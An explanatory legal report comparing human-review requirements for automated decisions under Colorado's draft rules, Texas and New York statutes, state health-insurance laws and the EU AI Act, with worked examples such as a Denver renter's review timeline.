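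The developer's duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence consequential decisions. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, against the chatbot's terms of use, is still a deployer and owes rejected applicants a review. But it will receive no instructions, and it is unlikely to have a reliable account of why the chatbot preferred one applicant to another. Its reviewer could ignore the ranking and decide afresh from the applications. This would be fair to the applicant but would not strictly meet the definition, which requires access to information about the output.

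### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

This limit on the right to review has two possible readings. It may set a threshold, so that a deployer owes either a full review or nothing, or a scale, so that a deployer that cannot reasonably afford a full review still owes as much as it can afford. The phrase "to the extent" suggests a scale. But the act defines meaningful human review by a fixed set of elements, and a review that left one out would not meet that definition.

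The August draft listed seven factors for a deployer to weigh together:

- the type of review required;
- the size of the harm;
- whether the harm is reversible;
- the value of reviewing the available primary evidence;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The deployer had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable, so a general statement that reviews are expensive would fail. The cost also depends on how many people ask for a review, which may be far fewer than the number refused. Suppose a lender turns down 10,000 applications a month, one in 50 of those applicants asks for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes. The reviews would take 150 hours a month, roughly the work of one full-time employee, which is a modest expense for a national lender. If half of the applicants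 asked, the lender would need about 25 reviewers and would have a much stronger argument about cost.

The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the harm was "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. In the draft's main example, a property company uses software to decide which low-income tenants may renew their leases. The software predicts that one tenant will not pay. The tenant obtains the data and finds that it includes rental violations but not the investigations that cleared her of fault. Running the software again would not help because it would still lack that information, so the reviewer has to consider her evidence. The presumption applied because the draft treated the loss of the lease as a denial of housing.

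The example doesn't explain why the harm is irreversible, which matters for people in Louis's position. A tenant who loses a lease has to leave her home, but an applicant refused one flat can in principle try another, so a landlord could argue that the harm is neither severe nor irreversible. However, Louis applied with a housing voucher, and few landlords may be willing to accept one. The draft told reviewers to consider individual circumstances, but only when choosing the type of review.

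In a variation on this example, the tenant's data are correct, she has no violations and has always paid on time, yet the software still rates her as a bad risk. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and decides to audit the tool. If the deployer cannot fix it, the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence from the beginning. It seems better to consider that evidence before the audit, because a property manager can read a rent ledger in ten minutes, while the deployer may be unable to audit a developer's model at all.

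The draft's third example, about a shop's credit card, is harder to reconcile with the act. The software refuses a customer at the till, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the minimum and confirms the refusal. According to the draft, the reviewer did not have to examine the underlying evidence "because the ADMT functioned as expected". But the statutory definition requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence and not to default to the output. Checking that the software worked as intended does not obviously meet either requirement.

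The best defence of the example is that only the score was relevant under a fixed minimum. But a deployer could then make any refusal fit the example by adopting a fixed minimum, and its reviewers would never have to read anything an applicant sent. If the example stays in the final rules, it will probably limit the right to review more than any of the seven factors.

### The objections

#### Business groups

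The US Chamber of Commerce's main legal objection to the October draft was that Rule 8.7 is more prescriptive than the statute. According to Crenshaw, the statute "requires only" review by a trained individual with authority to override the decision.

The Chamber's version of the test misstates the statute by leaving out the requirements on primary evidence, defaulting to the output, and information about the tool. Those are the requirements that make the reviewer work on the individual case. Without them, a trained manager with full authority could meet the test by glancing at the score and confirming it, which would not satisfy the act.

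The Chamber takes a different view when review can help keep a deployer's decision outside the act. Its proposed test for material influence gives weight to an independent review of relevant information. It is hard to see why a reviewer should have to look at the evidence in that case but not when a rejected applicant asks for a review under the act.

The Chamber's broader complaint is stronger. The act does not mention independence, freedom from steering or the suspension of outcomes, and the legislature could have included them. The act tells the attorney general to "clarify and implement" its provisions on review. Rules on the content of training clearly fit, since the act requires training without describing it. Deadlines fit too, because a right to review would be easy to defeat without them. The bar on ADMT assistance is a plausible way to stop reviewers defaulting to a machine's output.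 The provision suspending the outcome is the most open to challenge, because it changes the deployer's position before anyone has found a mistake.

AFSA (2026), a trade association for the consumer credit industry, wrote that in high-volume lending, a documented policy rule, such as a bankruptcy trigger or a minimum score, often decides the outcome rather than case-by-case human analysis. It was discussing whether the act covers these decisions, but such rules also affect review. If a reviewer can only confirm that an applicant was below the minimum, the authority to override means little. If reviewers can make exceptions, some will be more generous than others, and the lender may face claims that its exceptions favour one group. A lender can reduce that risk by writing down the grounds for an exception and checking how its reviewers apply them, but this adds to the cost of review.

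SIFMA asked the department to expressly allow businesses to deny human review in some situations. The act already allows a refusal when review is not commercially reasonable, so the main benefit to firms would be knowing in advance which requests they could reject. Under the August draft, a firm would have to weigh the factors and produce evidence. A fixed list of exceptions would save that effort but exclude the unusual applicants for whom an appeal to a person is most useful.

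Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups criticised the short implementation period at the October hearing. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, had already warned in August, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), that the rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest. A deployer that waited for the adopted text had about six weeks to appoint and train its reviewers. The Chamber would have accepted staged dates and suggested that human review be among the first duties to apply.

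The Chamber also objected to the October draft's inclusion of a tool's final score or rank in the personal data that a deployer must give people on request. Crenshaw argues that disclosure could help people reverse-engineer a lender's model or commit fraud, and wants deployers to disclose the categories of underlying data instead. One person's score reveals little about a model, although a large collection of scores and inputs might reveal more. Without the score, an applicant cannot tell how close they came to succeeding, or notice that the score is clearly inconsistent with their record. That makes it harder to write a request that a reviewer can act on.

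#### Consumer groups

Consumer groups object that the draft rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) welcomed the rulemaking in July in joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, but by October it was concerned that the drafts contained too many loopholes. EPIC reports that its counsel, Kara Williams, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would allow deployers "to continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

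The August review rule gives this criticism some support. The reviewer had to be independent "whenever feasible", the deployer had to suspend the outcome "where possible", and the right itself depended on commercial reasonableness. Each qualification is defensible for a small business, but a large one could use all of them together, and the applicant would usually have no way to check its claims. Under the act, the burden of proof helps only if the attorney general asks the deployer for the evidence.

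A related criticism is that people cannot use a right to review if they don't know what to challenge. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that an affected person must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill also asks for records of what reviewers considered. The August draft's list of records included the evidence "available to the reviewer", so a deployer could truthfully record that two references were available even if nobody had opened them, although the written reasons might reveal this.

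### Worked example: a refusal on 4 January 2027

A renter applies for an apartment in Denver. The landlord's screening tool gives her a low score based on her credit history, debts and evictions, and on 4 January 2027 a leasing agent refuses her because of the score. The act took effect three days earlier, so it covers this refusal.

| Date | Step | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The landlord refuses the application | |
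| 3 February | Last day to send the disclosure | The act: 30 days after the decision |
| 10 February | The landlord receives her request for review | |
| 20 February | Last day to confirm the request | Adopted rules: 10 days |
| 27 March | Last day to finish the review | Adopted rules: 45 days |

The last two dates are Saturdays, so a careful landlord would aim for the Fridays before them. The 10 and 45 days both run from the request, so the 45 days do not restart when the landlord confirms receipt.

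The disclosure describes the tool's role in the decision and how the renter can request a review. Under the August draft, it would also include her score and the main reasons for the refusal. Neither the act nor that draft's review rule sets a deadline for requests, so she can still ask after a week's delay. She uses the landlord's online form to explain that she has little credit history because she has never borrowed. She attaches letters from two previous landlords and three years of bank statements showing her rent payments.

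The landlord gives the request to a regional manager who did not make the decision and does not work under the leasing agent. The manager reads the developer's instructions and learns that the score does not take rent payments into account. There is no sign of a malfunction, so running the tool again would produce the same result. The manager therefore reads the letters, compares the bank statements with the rent that the renter says she paid, and calls one of the landlords to confirm the dates. Before returning to the score, the manager writes down that the renter is likely to pay. Her score is low because she has borrowed little, and the bank statements show what the landlord was using the score to judge, which is whether she is likely to pay rent. The manager overrides the refusal and cites those documents to explain why.

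The renter might have preferred to see her data before making her case. If she had asked for it on 3 February, the August draft would have given the deployer up to 45 days to respond, until 20 March. A review requested that day could have lasted until 4 May, 120 days after the refusal. She could have asked for the data and the review together, but the reviewer might then have finished before she saw the data.

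Even on the faster timetable, the landlord can take until 27 March, 82 days after the refusal. By then it will probably have let the flat to someone else. The August draft would have required the landlord to suspend the refusal if possible, but only from the date of her request, when the flat had already been on the market for more than five weeks. The manager could offer her the next vacant flat on the same terms, but the act does not require this.

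## What Texas requires, and stricter rules for governments and health insurers

If the renter had applied in Dallas instead of Denver, she could not have demanded a review, because the Texas act, TRAIGA, gives nobody a right to one. The first version of the bill would have let some people appeal. States that require a human to take part in the original decision have mostly applied that rule to government agencies and health insurers. New York twice enacted such a rule for its agencies and both times repealed it before it took effect.

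### What TRAIGA contains

The Texas Legislature passed TRAIGA as House Bill 149. Its main duties, now in chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, are a disclosure rule and a list of bans.

The disclosure rule applies to government agencies and health-care providers. An agency that offers the public an AI system to interact with, such as a chatbot on a benefits website, must tell people that it is AI, even if that is obvious. A health-care provider must give the same notice by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The provider must state that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, wording that fits a chatbot better than software a doctor uses to analyse a scan. Private landlords, employers and lenders do not have to disclose their use of AI under this rule.

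Most of the bans depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Other bans apply only if the "sole intent" is to infringe constitutional rights or to produce certain illegal sexual material. Government bodies may not give people social scores. They also may not use biometric data to identify people without consent if gathering it would infringe their rights. This last ban depends on purpose and effect rather than on intent to harm.

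TRAIGA's discrimination ban would have helped Mary Louis little. She and the other plaintiffs relied largely on the SafeRent score's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers. Under TRAIGA, a disparate impact (when a neutral rule falls harder on one group) is not enough by itself to prove the intent the ban requires. Federal housing law would still apply in Texas. TRAIGA also doesn't help someone whose score includes another person's eviction, because an honest mistake breaches none of its bans.

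TRAIGA mentions a deployer's own oversight only once, in a list of what the attorney general may ask for when investigating a complaint. One item is a "high-level description" of the deployer's monitoring, including its "oversight, use, and learning process". The act does not require such a process, so a deployer without one could admit this without breaching the act.

### The first bill and its appeal right

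The phrase about oversight comes from House Bill 1709, which would have required deployers of high-risk systems to write an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would have had to describe the oversight process and the system's purpose, inputs, performance, known limitations and risks of discrimination. The deployer would have had to keep it for at least three years after last using the system. House Bill 149 turned several of these items, almost word for word, into questions an investigator can ask, so a deployer has to answer them only if it attracts a complaint.

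House Bill 1709 would also have required that people who interacted with a high-risk system receive a notice describing "any human components of the system" and how they worked with the automated ones. An applicant would have learned whether a person took part in the decision, but the bill did not require a person to take part.

The bill covered appeals in part of one sentence, which let a consumer appeal a consequential decision "made by" a high-risk system if it had an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bill set no deadline, gave no one the power to change the result, and did not require a human to hear the appeal, so a deployer could have argued that running the software again was enough. Colorado's 2024 act was also vague about appeals, but it required human review where technically feasible.

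The same sentence gave people a right to an explanation of the system's role, in words very close to Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Article 86 provides for an explanation but no appeal, so the Texas drafters added the appeal, and they left two other gaps in it. A system counted as high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a decision, but the appeal covered only decisions "made by" the system. A landlord who signed a refusal could have replied that he had made the decision. The bill also listed employment among its consequential decisions, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context, so a rejected job applicant might have had no appeal.

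### Why Texas narrowed the bill

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored both bills, spoke to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, after the governor signed the second in June 2025. "We didn't want to be overburdensome," he said, and he said legislators had listened to industry. Colorado's 2024 act regulated high-risk uses, but he wanted Texas to prevent and respond to harm from misuse.

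Concern about burdens better explains why Texas dropped the annual assessments than why it dropped the appeal. An assessment costs money even if nothing goes wrong, but an appeal costs money only when someone objects. The legislature could have dropped the assessments and kept the appeal, which is roughly what Colorado did in 2026.

Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to the IAPP that the legislature may also have scaled the bill back to placate Congress, which was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. This was probably not the main reason, because Capriglione said that most of the work came before Congress floated the moratorium, and the Texas House passed House Bill 149 on 23 April 2025, some weeks before the proposal appeared. Governor Greg Abbott was concerned about possible federal action, however. In a statement filed with the Legislature's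 final text of the bill, he wrote that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would provide, and that he would tell agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law did prohibit state enforcement.

Brown is clearly right that the intent requirement limits the act's effect on private companies. That requirement also makes one of Capriglione's examples hard to follow. He described an insurer whose AI tool wrongly refused cover to 5,000 homeowners and said the insurer could be liable for each refusal. But a wrongful refusal does not in itself breach TRAIGA. The discrimination ban requires intent, and it does not apply to insurers providing insurance services if other statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices cover them.

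### New York's rule for state agencies

The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, was much stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024. It barred state agencies from using or buying an automated system to deliver public benefits, or to perform other functions that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare, unless the system was subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review".

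The act defined this as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" by people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functions, were trained to use it, and had the authority to alter the decision under review. Colorado later used the same term, but it requires reviewers to be trained in conducting a review, where New York required training in using the system. Colorado also requires reviewers to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. New York had no equivalent requirements, so an official who understood the software might have qualified without opening the claimant's file.

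It is also unclear whether New York's reviewers had to look at every case. "Oversight and control" of a process suggests supervising the whole system, like the EU's human oversight, while "the decision under review" suggests looking at individual cases. An agency with 200,000 benefit claims a year would have needed to know which reading applied to plan its staffing.

The impact assessment was easier to enforce. At least one person responsible for the review had to sign it, so an official's name would have been attached to the claim that the system was lawful. The agency had to repeat the assessment at least every two years, publish it with limited redactions, and stop using the system if it found discriminatory or biased outcomes.

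None of these requirements ever applied to an agency. The main provisions were due to take effect in December 2025, but the New York State Senate's *S. 822* removed both the definition and the duty, and Hochul signed it on 14 February 2025, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The bill replaced them with a yearly public list of the software that agencies use in employment decisions about their own staff, and a statewide inventory of AI systems.

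A second act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, created a new Article 5 of the State Technology Law with an almost identical definition of meaningful human review that also covered local government. The duty was weaker. In the New York State Senate's *S. 7599-B* (2025), a late draft of that act, the term appeared only in the rules on impact assessments. These rules referred to tools that another section permitted "with continued and operational meaningful human review", but that section only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. The drafters had apparently kept the old wording without the prohibition it had depended on.

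Article 5 would have taken effect in December 2026, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026) repealed it first. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) dates the signature to 13 February 2026. Online copies of the law can be out of date. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501* (2026), an unofficial copy of the code, still showed the definition two weeks after that date, with a note that it would expire in July 2028. The index in the New York State Senate's *State Technology Law* (2026), updated at the same time, lists only four articles.

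The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* describes this sequence and attributes the reversals to private negotiations between the governor and legislative leaders, which left little public record. In the memorandum for the first repeal, the sponsor called some provisions unnecessarily burdensome. The institute, a think tank, opposes the act's job protections, but its account of the repeals matches the bills.

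Those job protections survived, and they indirectly affect human review. Until July 2028, a state or local employer may not transfer duties that its employees currently perform to an AI system. If caseworkers now decide benefit claims, the agency cannot let AI decide them instead. But the rule does not require caseworkers to decide claims well, and one who approves every AI recommendation without reading it arguably still performs the duty. The rule also does not protect work that no employee does yet, because the first repeal removed a ban on transferring future duties. The Manhattan Institute argues that the remaining rule prevents almost any productivity gain from AI. Its evidence does not fully support that claim, since it found no formal disputes under the act, and the definition of an AI system excludes basic automation.

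### Texas agencies and their "heightened scrutiny" systems

A separate Texas law, *S.B. No. 1964*, took effect on 1 September 2025 and applies to state agencies and local governments. Its strictest rules cover "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are intended to make a consequential decision about access to a government service or to be a "controlling factor" in such a decision.

An output is a controlling factor if it is the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that an official uses it without human review or without "meaningful consideration by a human". It is also a controlling factor if it is capable of altering the outcome. The second condition matters more in practice, because the rules still apply to an agency that adds a conscientious reviewer if the output could change the result. In that respect the test resembles Colorado's 2026 act more than California's regulations.

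The exclusions narrow that breadth somewhat. They leave out systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, prepare for an assessment, improve finished human work or detect patterns in past decisions. The EU AI Act has a similar list but, unlike Texas, it excludes pattern-detection tools only if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that sorts benefit files before a caseworker reads them might also be excluded as preparation, even if the caseworker rarely looks beyond the first few.

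The act left the details of human oversight to the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, which had to write a code of ethics covering "human oversight and control" and redress. Public bodies had to adopt the code. The proposed version required agencies to document compliance and train staff to monitor and validate AI outputs, according to GovTech's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use*. The department's board adopted the rules in February 2026, and agencies were beginning to work under them by May, according to GovTech.

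According to the University of Texas at El Paso's *TAC219 General Information*, people must be able to review an AI system's inputs and outputs and to disable a system that produces harmful or inaccurate results, and higher-risk systems need more oversight. These requirements give people power over the system but do not oblige anyone to review a particular claim, and Senate Bill 1964 gives the claimant no right to request such a review.

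A claimant may complain through the attorney general's website and request an explanation from the technology department, which will usually not be the body that refused the claim. Agencies must also assess the risks of their heightened scrutiny systems, but the assessments are confidential. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor described the bill's aim as a "clear, enforceable framework". The attorney general can seek an injunction, and an agency can cancel the contract of a vendor that does not fix a violation. But a claimant whose application was wrongly refused has to rely on whatever appeal the benefit programme already offers.

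### Who may refuse medical care

Health insurers use *utilisation review* to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The insurer or its agent compares the doctor's request with clinical criteria and approves or refuses cover. Software can do this quickly, but several states now limit its use for refusals while leaving insurers free to automate approvals. This distinction makes sense for patients, because a mistaken refusal may leave them untreated, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

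California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer may still use software, but it must take account of the patient's own records and may not rely solely on group data.

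Texas Senate Bill 815 instead prohibits whoever carries out the review from letting software make, "wholly or partly", an adverse determination, meaning a refusal on medical grounds. The ban covers plans issued or renewed since 1 January 2026, but the law still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection. It does not mention delay, so a system that repeatedly asks a doctor for more paperwork might be lawful as long as it never refuses the request.

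The enacted section does not name a human decision-maker. An earlier committee version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* did, reserving the decision to an appropriate physician, dentist or other licensed person. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) describes the law as requiring "an appropriately trained and qualified human reviewer". That is a reasonable reading of the law as a whole, because Texas already required a licensed physician to direct utilisation review, although directing the review does not mean making each decision.

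The committee version also barred software from suggesting, recommending or assisting in a refusal, but the legislature dropped those words. An insurer could therefore argue that software may recommend a refusal as long as a person makes the decision. A patient could answer that "partly" must have some meaning, and that software has made at least part of the decision when a doctor signs its recommendation unread. The patient's reading seems better when the doctor adds nothing, but it is harder to apply when the doctor reads the whole record and happens to agree. The US Chamber of Commerce raised the same problem about Colorado's presumption.

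Other states have chosen different wording:

- Maryland has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care since October 2025.
- Since January 2026, Nebraska has forbidden an AI-based algorithm from being the "sole basis" for doing so on grounds of medical necessity.
- Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually since July 2026. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

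Nebraska's wording is the weakest of the three because an insurer could argue that a brief look by an employee means the algorithm was not the only basis for the decision. The word "solely" in the GDPR caused the same difficulty.

In a June 2026 bulletin, the Texas Department of Insurance (2026) urged insurers to consult the state's code of ethics for government AI, including its principle of human oversight. The code does not bind private insurers, and Texas regulators have added no new duties.

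### A licence or a description

Laws that require a person to take part in the decision set different criteria for who that person can be. California and Arizona rely mainly on a professional qualification, while New York's repealed act described what the reviewer had to know and be able to do.

| Law | Who must act | What that person must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, LOADinG Act | Trained people with authority to alter the decision | Review, oversee and control the process | Repealed before taking effect, as was its successor |
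| Texas, SB 1964 and code of ethics | Agency staff, with no set qualification | Be able to review inputs and outputs and disable the system | In force |
| Texas, SB 815 | A person, since software may not | Make the adverse determination | In force for plans issued or renewed since 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed physician or competent health professional | Consider the recommendation, history and circumstances | In force since 1 January 2025 |
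| Arizona, HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial with independent judgment | In force since 1 July 2026 |

A licence is much easier to check than New York's standard. An auditor can take a sample of refusals, find the name on each and look it up in a public register. If a refusal has no name, or the name belongs to someone without a licence, no explanation can fix the problem. To check New York's standard, the auditor would have needed training records, delegations of authority and probably interviews, and might still not have known whether an official understood a system's limitations.

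The Texas ban on automated refusals looks stricter than California's rule but is harder to check. An auditor has to show that software made no part of the decision, and a person's name on the refusal letter doesn't prove that. This is presumably why Senate Bill 815 lets the insurance commissioner inspect an agent's use of such systems at any time.

A licence does not show whether its holder read the file. A doctor who signs 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each, and every refusal would pass the register check. Doctors at the insurer Cigna allegedly signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. California addresses this directly by listing what the professional must consider, and Arizona does so by requiring individual review. Because these rules describe a review rather than a qualification, the auditor again has to find out what somebody did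 with a file.

New York's description had the opposite weakness because it covered knowledge of the software but not of the subject. A reviewer of disability claims did not need to know anything about disability. A licensed professional has that knowledge, and a licensing board can discipline them for careless work, which gives them a reason to resist an employer who wants faster refusals. Requiring a licensed reviewer will be hard to apply to most of the decisions that Colorado's act covers, because there is no licence for judging job applicants, and a property manager's licence, where a state requires one, doesn't test the ability to assess a tenant's references.

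Health insurance also offers a reviewer from outside the company, which neither a licence nor a description provides. Under Texas's Senate Bill 815, a refusal notice must state the main reasons, the clinical basis and the source of the screening criteria, and explain how to appeal to an independent review organisation. Colorado's reviewer works for the deployer that refused the applicant, so the attorney general's August draft needed separate rules against steering and retaliation to protect that person's judgment. An outside reviewer has less need of such rules. But outside review costs money, an expense that is easier to justify for an operation than for a flat that another tenant may rent before the review is finished.

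## Building oversight into a system under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (the EU's word for the developer) to design a high-risk system from the start so that people can oversee it while it runs. By contrast, a doctor who reviews an insurer's refusals, or a manager who reviews a Denver landlord's refusals, works on one person's file at a time. Article 14 does not give anyone a right to have a decision reviewed. A rejected job applicant who suspects that nobody was watching the system can complain to a regulator, but cannot use Article 14 to make the employer reopen the file.

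High-risk systems are mainly those intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, along with safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft guidelines in which the Commission says that human involvement in a decision does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so an employer cannot take such software out of the category by having a recruiter make the final choice. In California, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a tool outside the regulations. The European approach makes sense for a design rule because the provider has to build the product before it knows how carefully each customer's staff will use it.

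### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs, the first of which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Someone must be able to follow the system while it is working, so a test before the sale or an annual audit would not be enough. The paragraph also mentions "human-machine interface tools", so the law regulates the overseer's interface as well as the model. A provider that gave an employer only a weekly spreadsheet of final scores would have trouble showing that anyone could oversee the scoring.

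Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to plan for the intended use and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a busy recruiter reading only the top of a ranked list. Oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot leave a known fault in the model and rely on a person to catch it. Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law who wrote a commentary on Article 14, similarly warns organisations in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) against relaxing their other safeguards because they have put a person in the loop.

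Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The act gives no scale for this, but a tool that emails rejections by itself needs more oversight than one that sorts a list for a recruiter to read. Providers build some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identify others for the deployer to put in place, such as a second reader for borderline cases. A provider may rely on one type alone, apparently even by leaving every measure to the deployer, but a system that nobody could inspect or stop would still fail paragraph 1.

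Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts "in a safe state".

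The power not to use the system is broader than the power to change one result. A recruiter could set aside the ranking for a whole vacancy, perhaps because the job is new and the tool has never ranked anyone for it. The stop button makes most sense for machinery. When an employer stops a ranking tool, the applications remain in the queue, so a safe state would presumably mean that no rejection goes out until a person has dealt with them.

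Article 14 does not require anyone to use these five abilities on a particular file. If a recruiter has all of them but never opens a low-ranked CV, the provider has probably still complied.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station camera against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of the article requires a person to check an individual result.

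The value of a second person depends on the two people checking "separately". If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But if the second checker can see that the first has already confirmed the match, or both look at the same blurred image beside the same high confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes and could do little better than one person.

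The requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to use remote identification, and their mistakes can lead to someone's detention, so a broad national exception could remove most of the protection. Article 26 separately provides that police who use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based "solely" on the output. One officer's confirmation might satisfy this limit.

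### What the deployer must arrange

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority was missing at the company that refused Mary Louis a flat. An override button is useless if the employer forbids staff to use it. "Support" is the vaguest requirement but may matter most in practice, since it could cover time, a manageable number of files and a manager who backs a recruiter for departing from the ranking.

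IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has had any training or can reverse a result without asking permission.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened a more general training duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus left the requirements for overseers unchanged, so an employer that gives its overseers only a general online course about AI may meet the literacy duty and still breach Article 26.

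Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Financial institutions can meet the ordinary monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them. These logs record what the software did. They will not show whether a recruiter opened a CV before rejecting the applicant, unless the provider designs them to record more. If an applicant first complains after six months, the employer may already have deleted the logs.

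### An explanation without a review

A deployer must tell people if it uses an Annex III system to make or assist a decision about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person's own view satisfies the second condition, so an employer cannot refuse to explain a rejection on the grounds that it did no harm.

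Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. That seems right for decisions that software makes alone. But the GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on how little a person contributed, whereas Article 86 covers any decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output". It could therefore apply to a job rejection that a recruiter considered properly and signed.

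BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation can help someone bring a discrimination claim or use their rights under the GDPR, but Article 86 itself gives them nobody to take the challenge to. Fink argues that people are not very good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but that they can give those affected an "ear" by listening to their side. On that view, the AI Act relies on overseers to check outputs, which people do badly, and leaves listening to those affected, which they do better, to other laws.

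### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus changed when these duties begin but did not amend Articles 14, 26 or 86. Its new Article 113(c) sets the dates for Articles 14 and 26 and for the classification rules. The transitional rules in Article 111 make the timing more complicated.

| Rule or system | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
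| Articles 14 and 26, systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 in principle, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

The exemption for existing systems is generous. The Omnibus's preamble explains that once a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a model on the market, it can keep selling that model after the deadline if the design stays the same. A provider could release a ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting Article 14. The provider would also have a reason not to improve the overseer's screen, since a redesign might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once. If a provider updates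 its software every month, the length of the exemption will depend on which changes count as significant.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Both predate the Omnibus, but the date still stands because the Omnibus delays only part of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for existing systems also covers the whole act, including Article 86. An employer is likely to raise both points if an applicant asks for an explanation in December 2026.

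Article 14 may never fully apply to some products. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can limit the act's requirements because existing product law already gives equivalent protection. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the act's direct scope, and the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The missing standards and guidelines

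The act does not define "effectively" or "commensurate". It relies on harmonised standards to make such words precise enough to test. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the corresponding requirement. A standard on oversight could, for instance, require a trial with *seeded cases* (cases with a known error) and set the share that overseers must catch.

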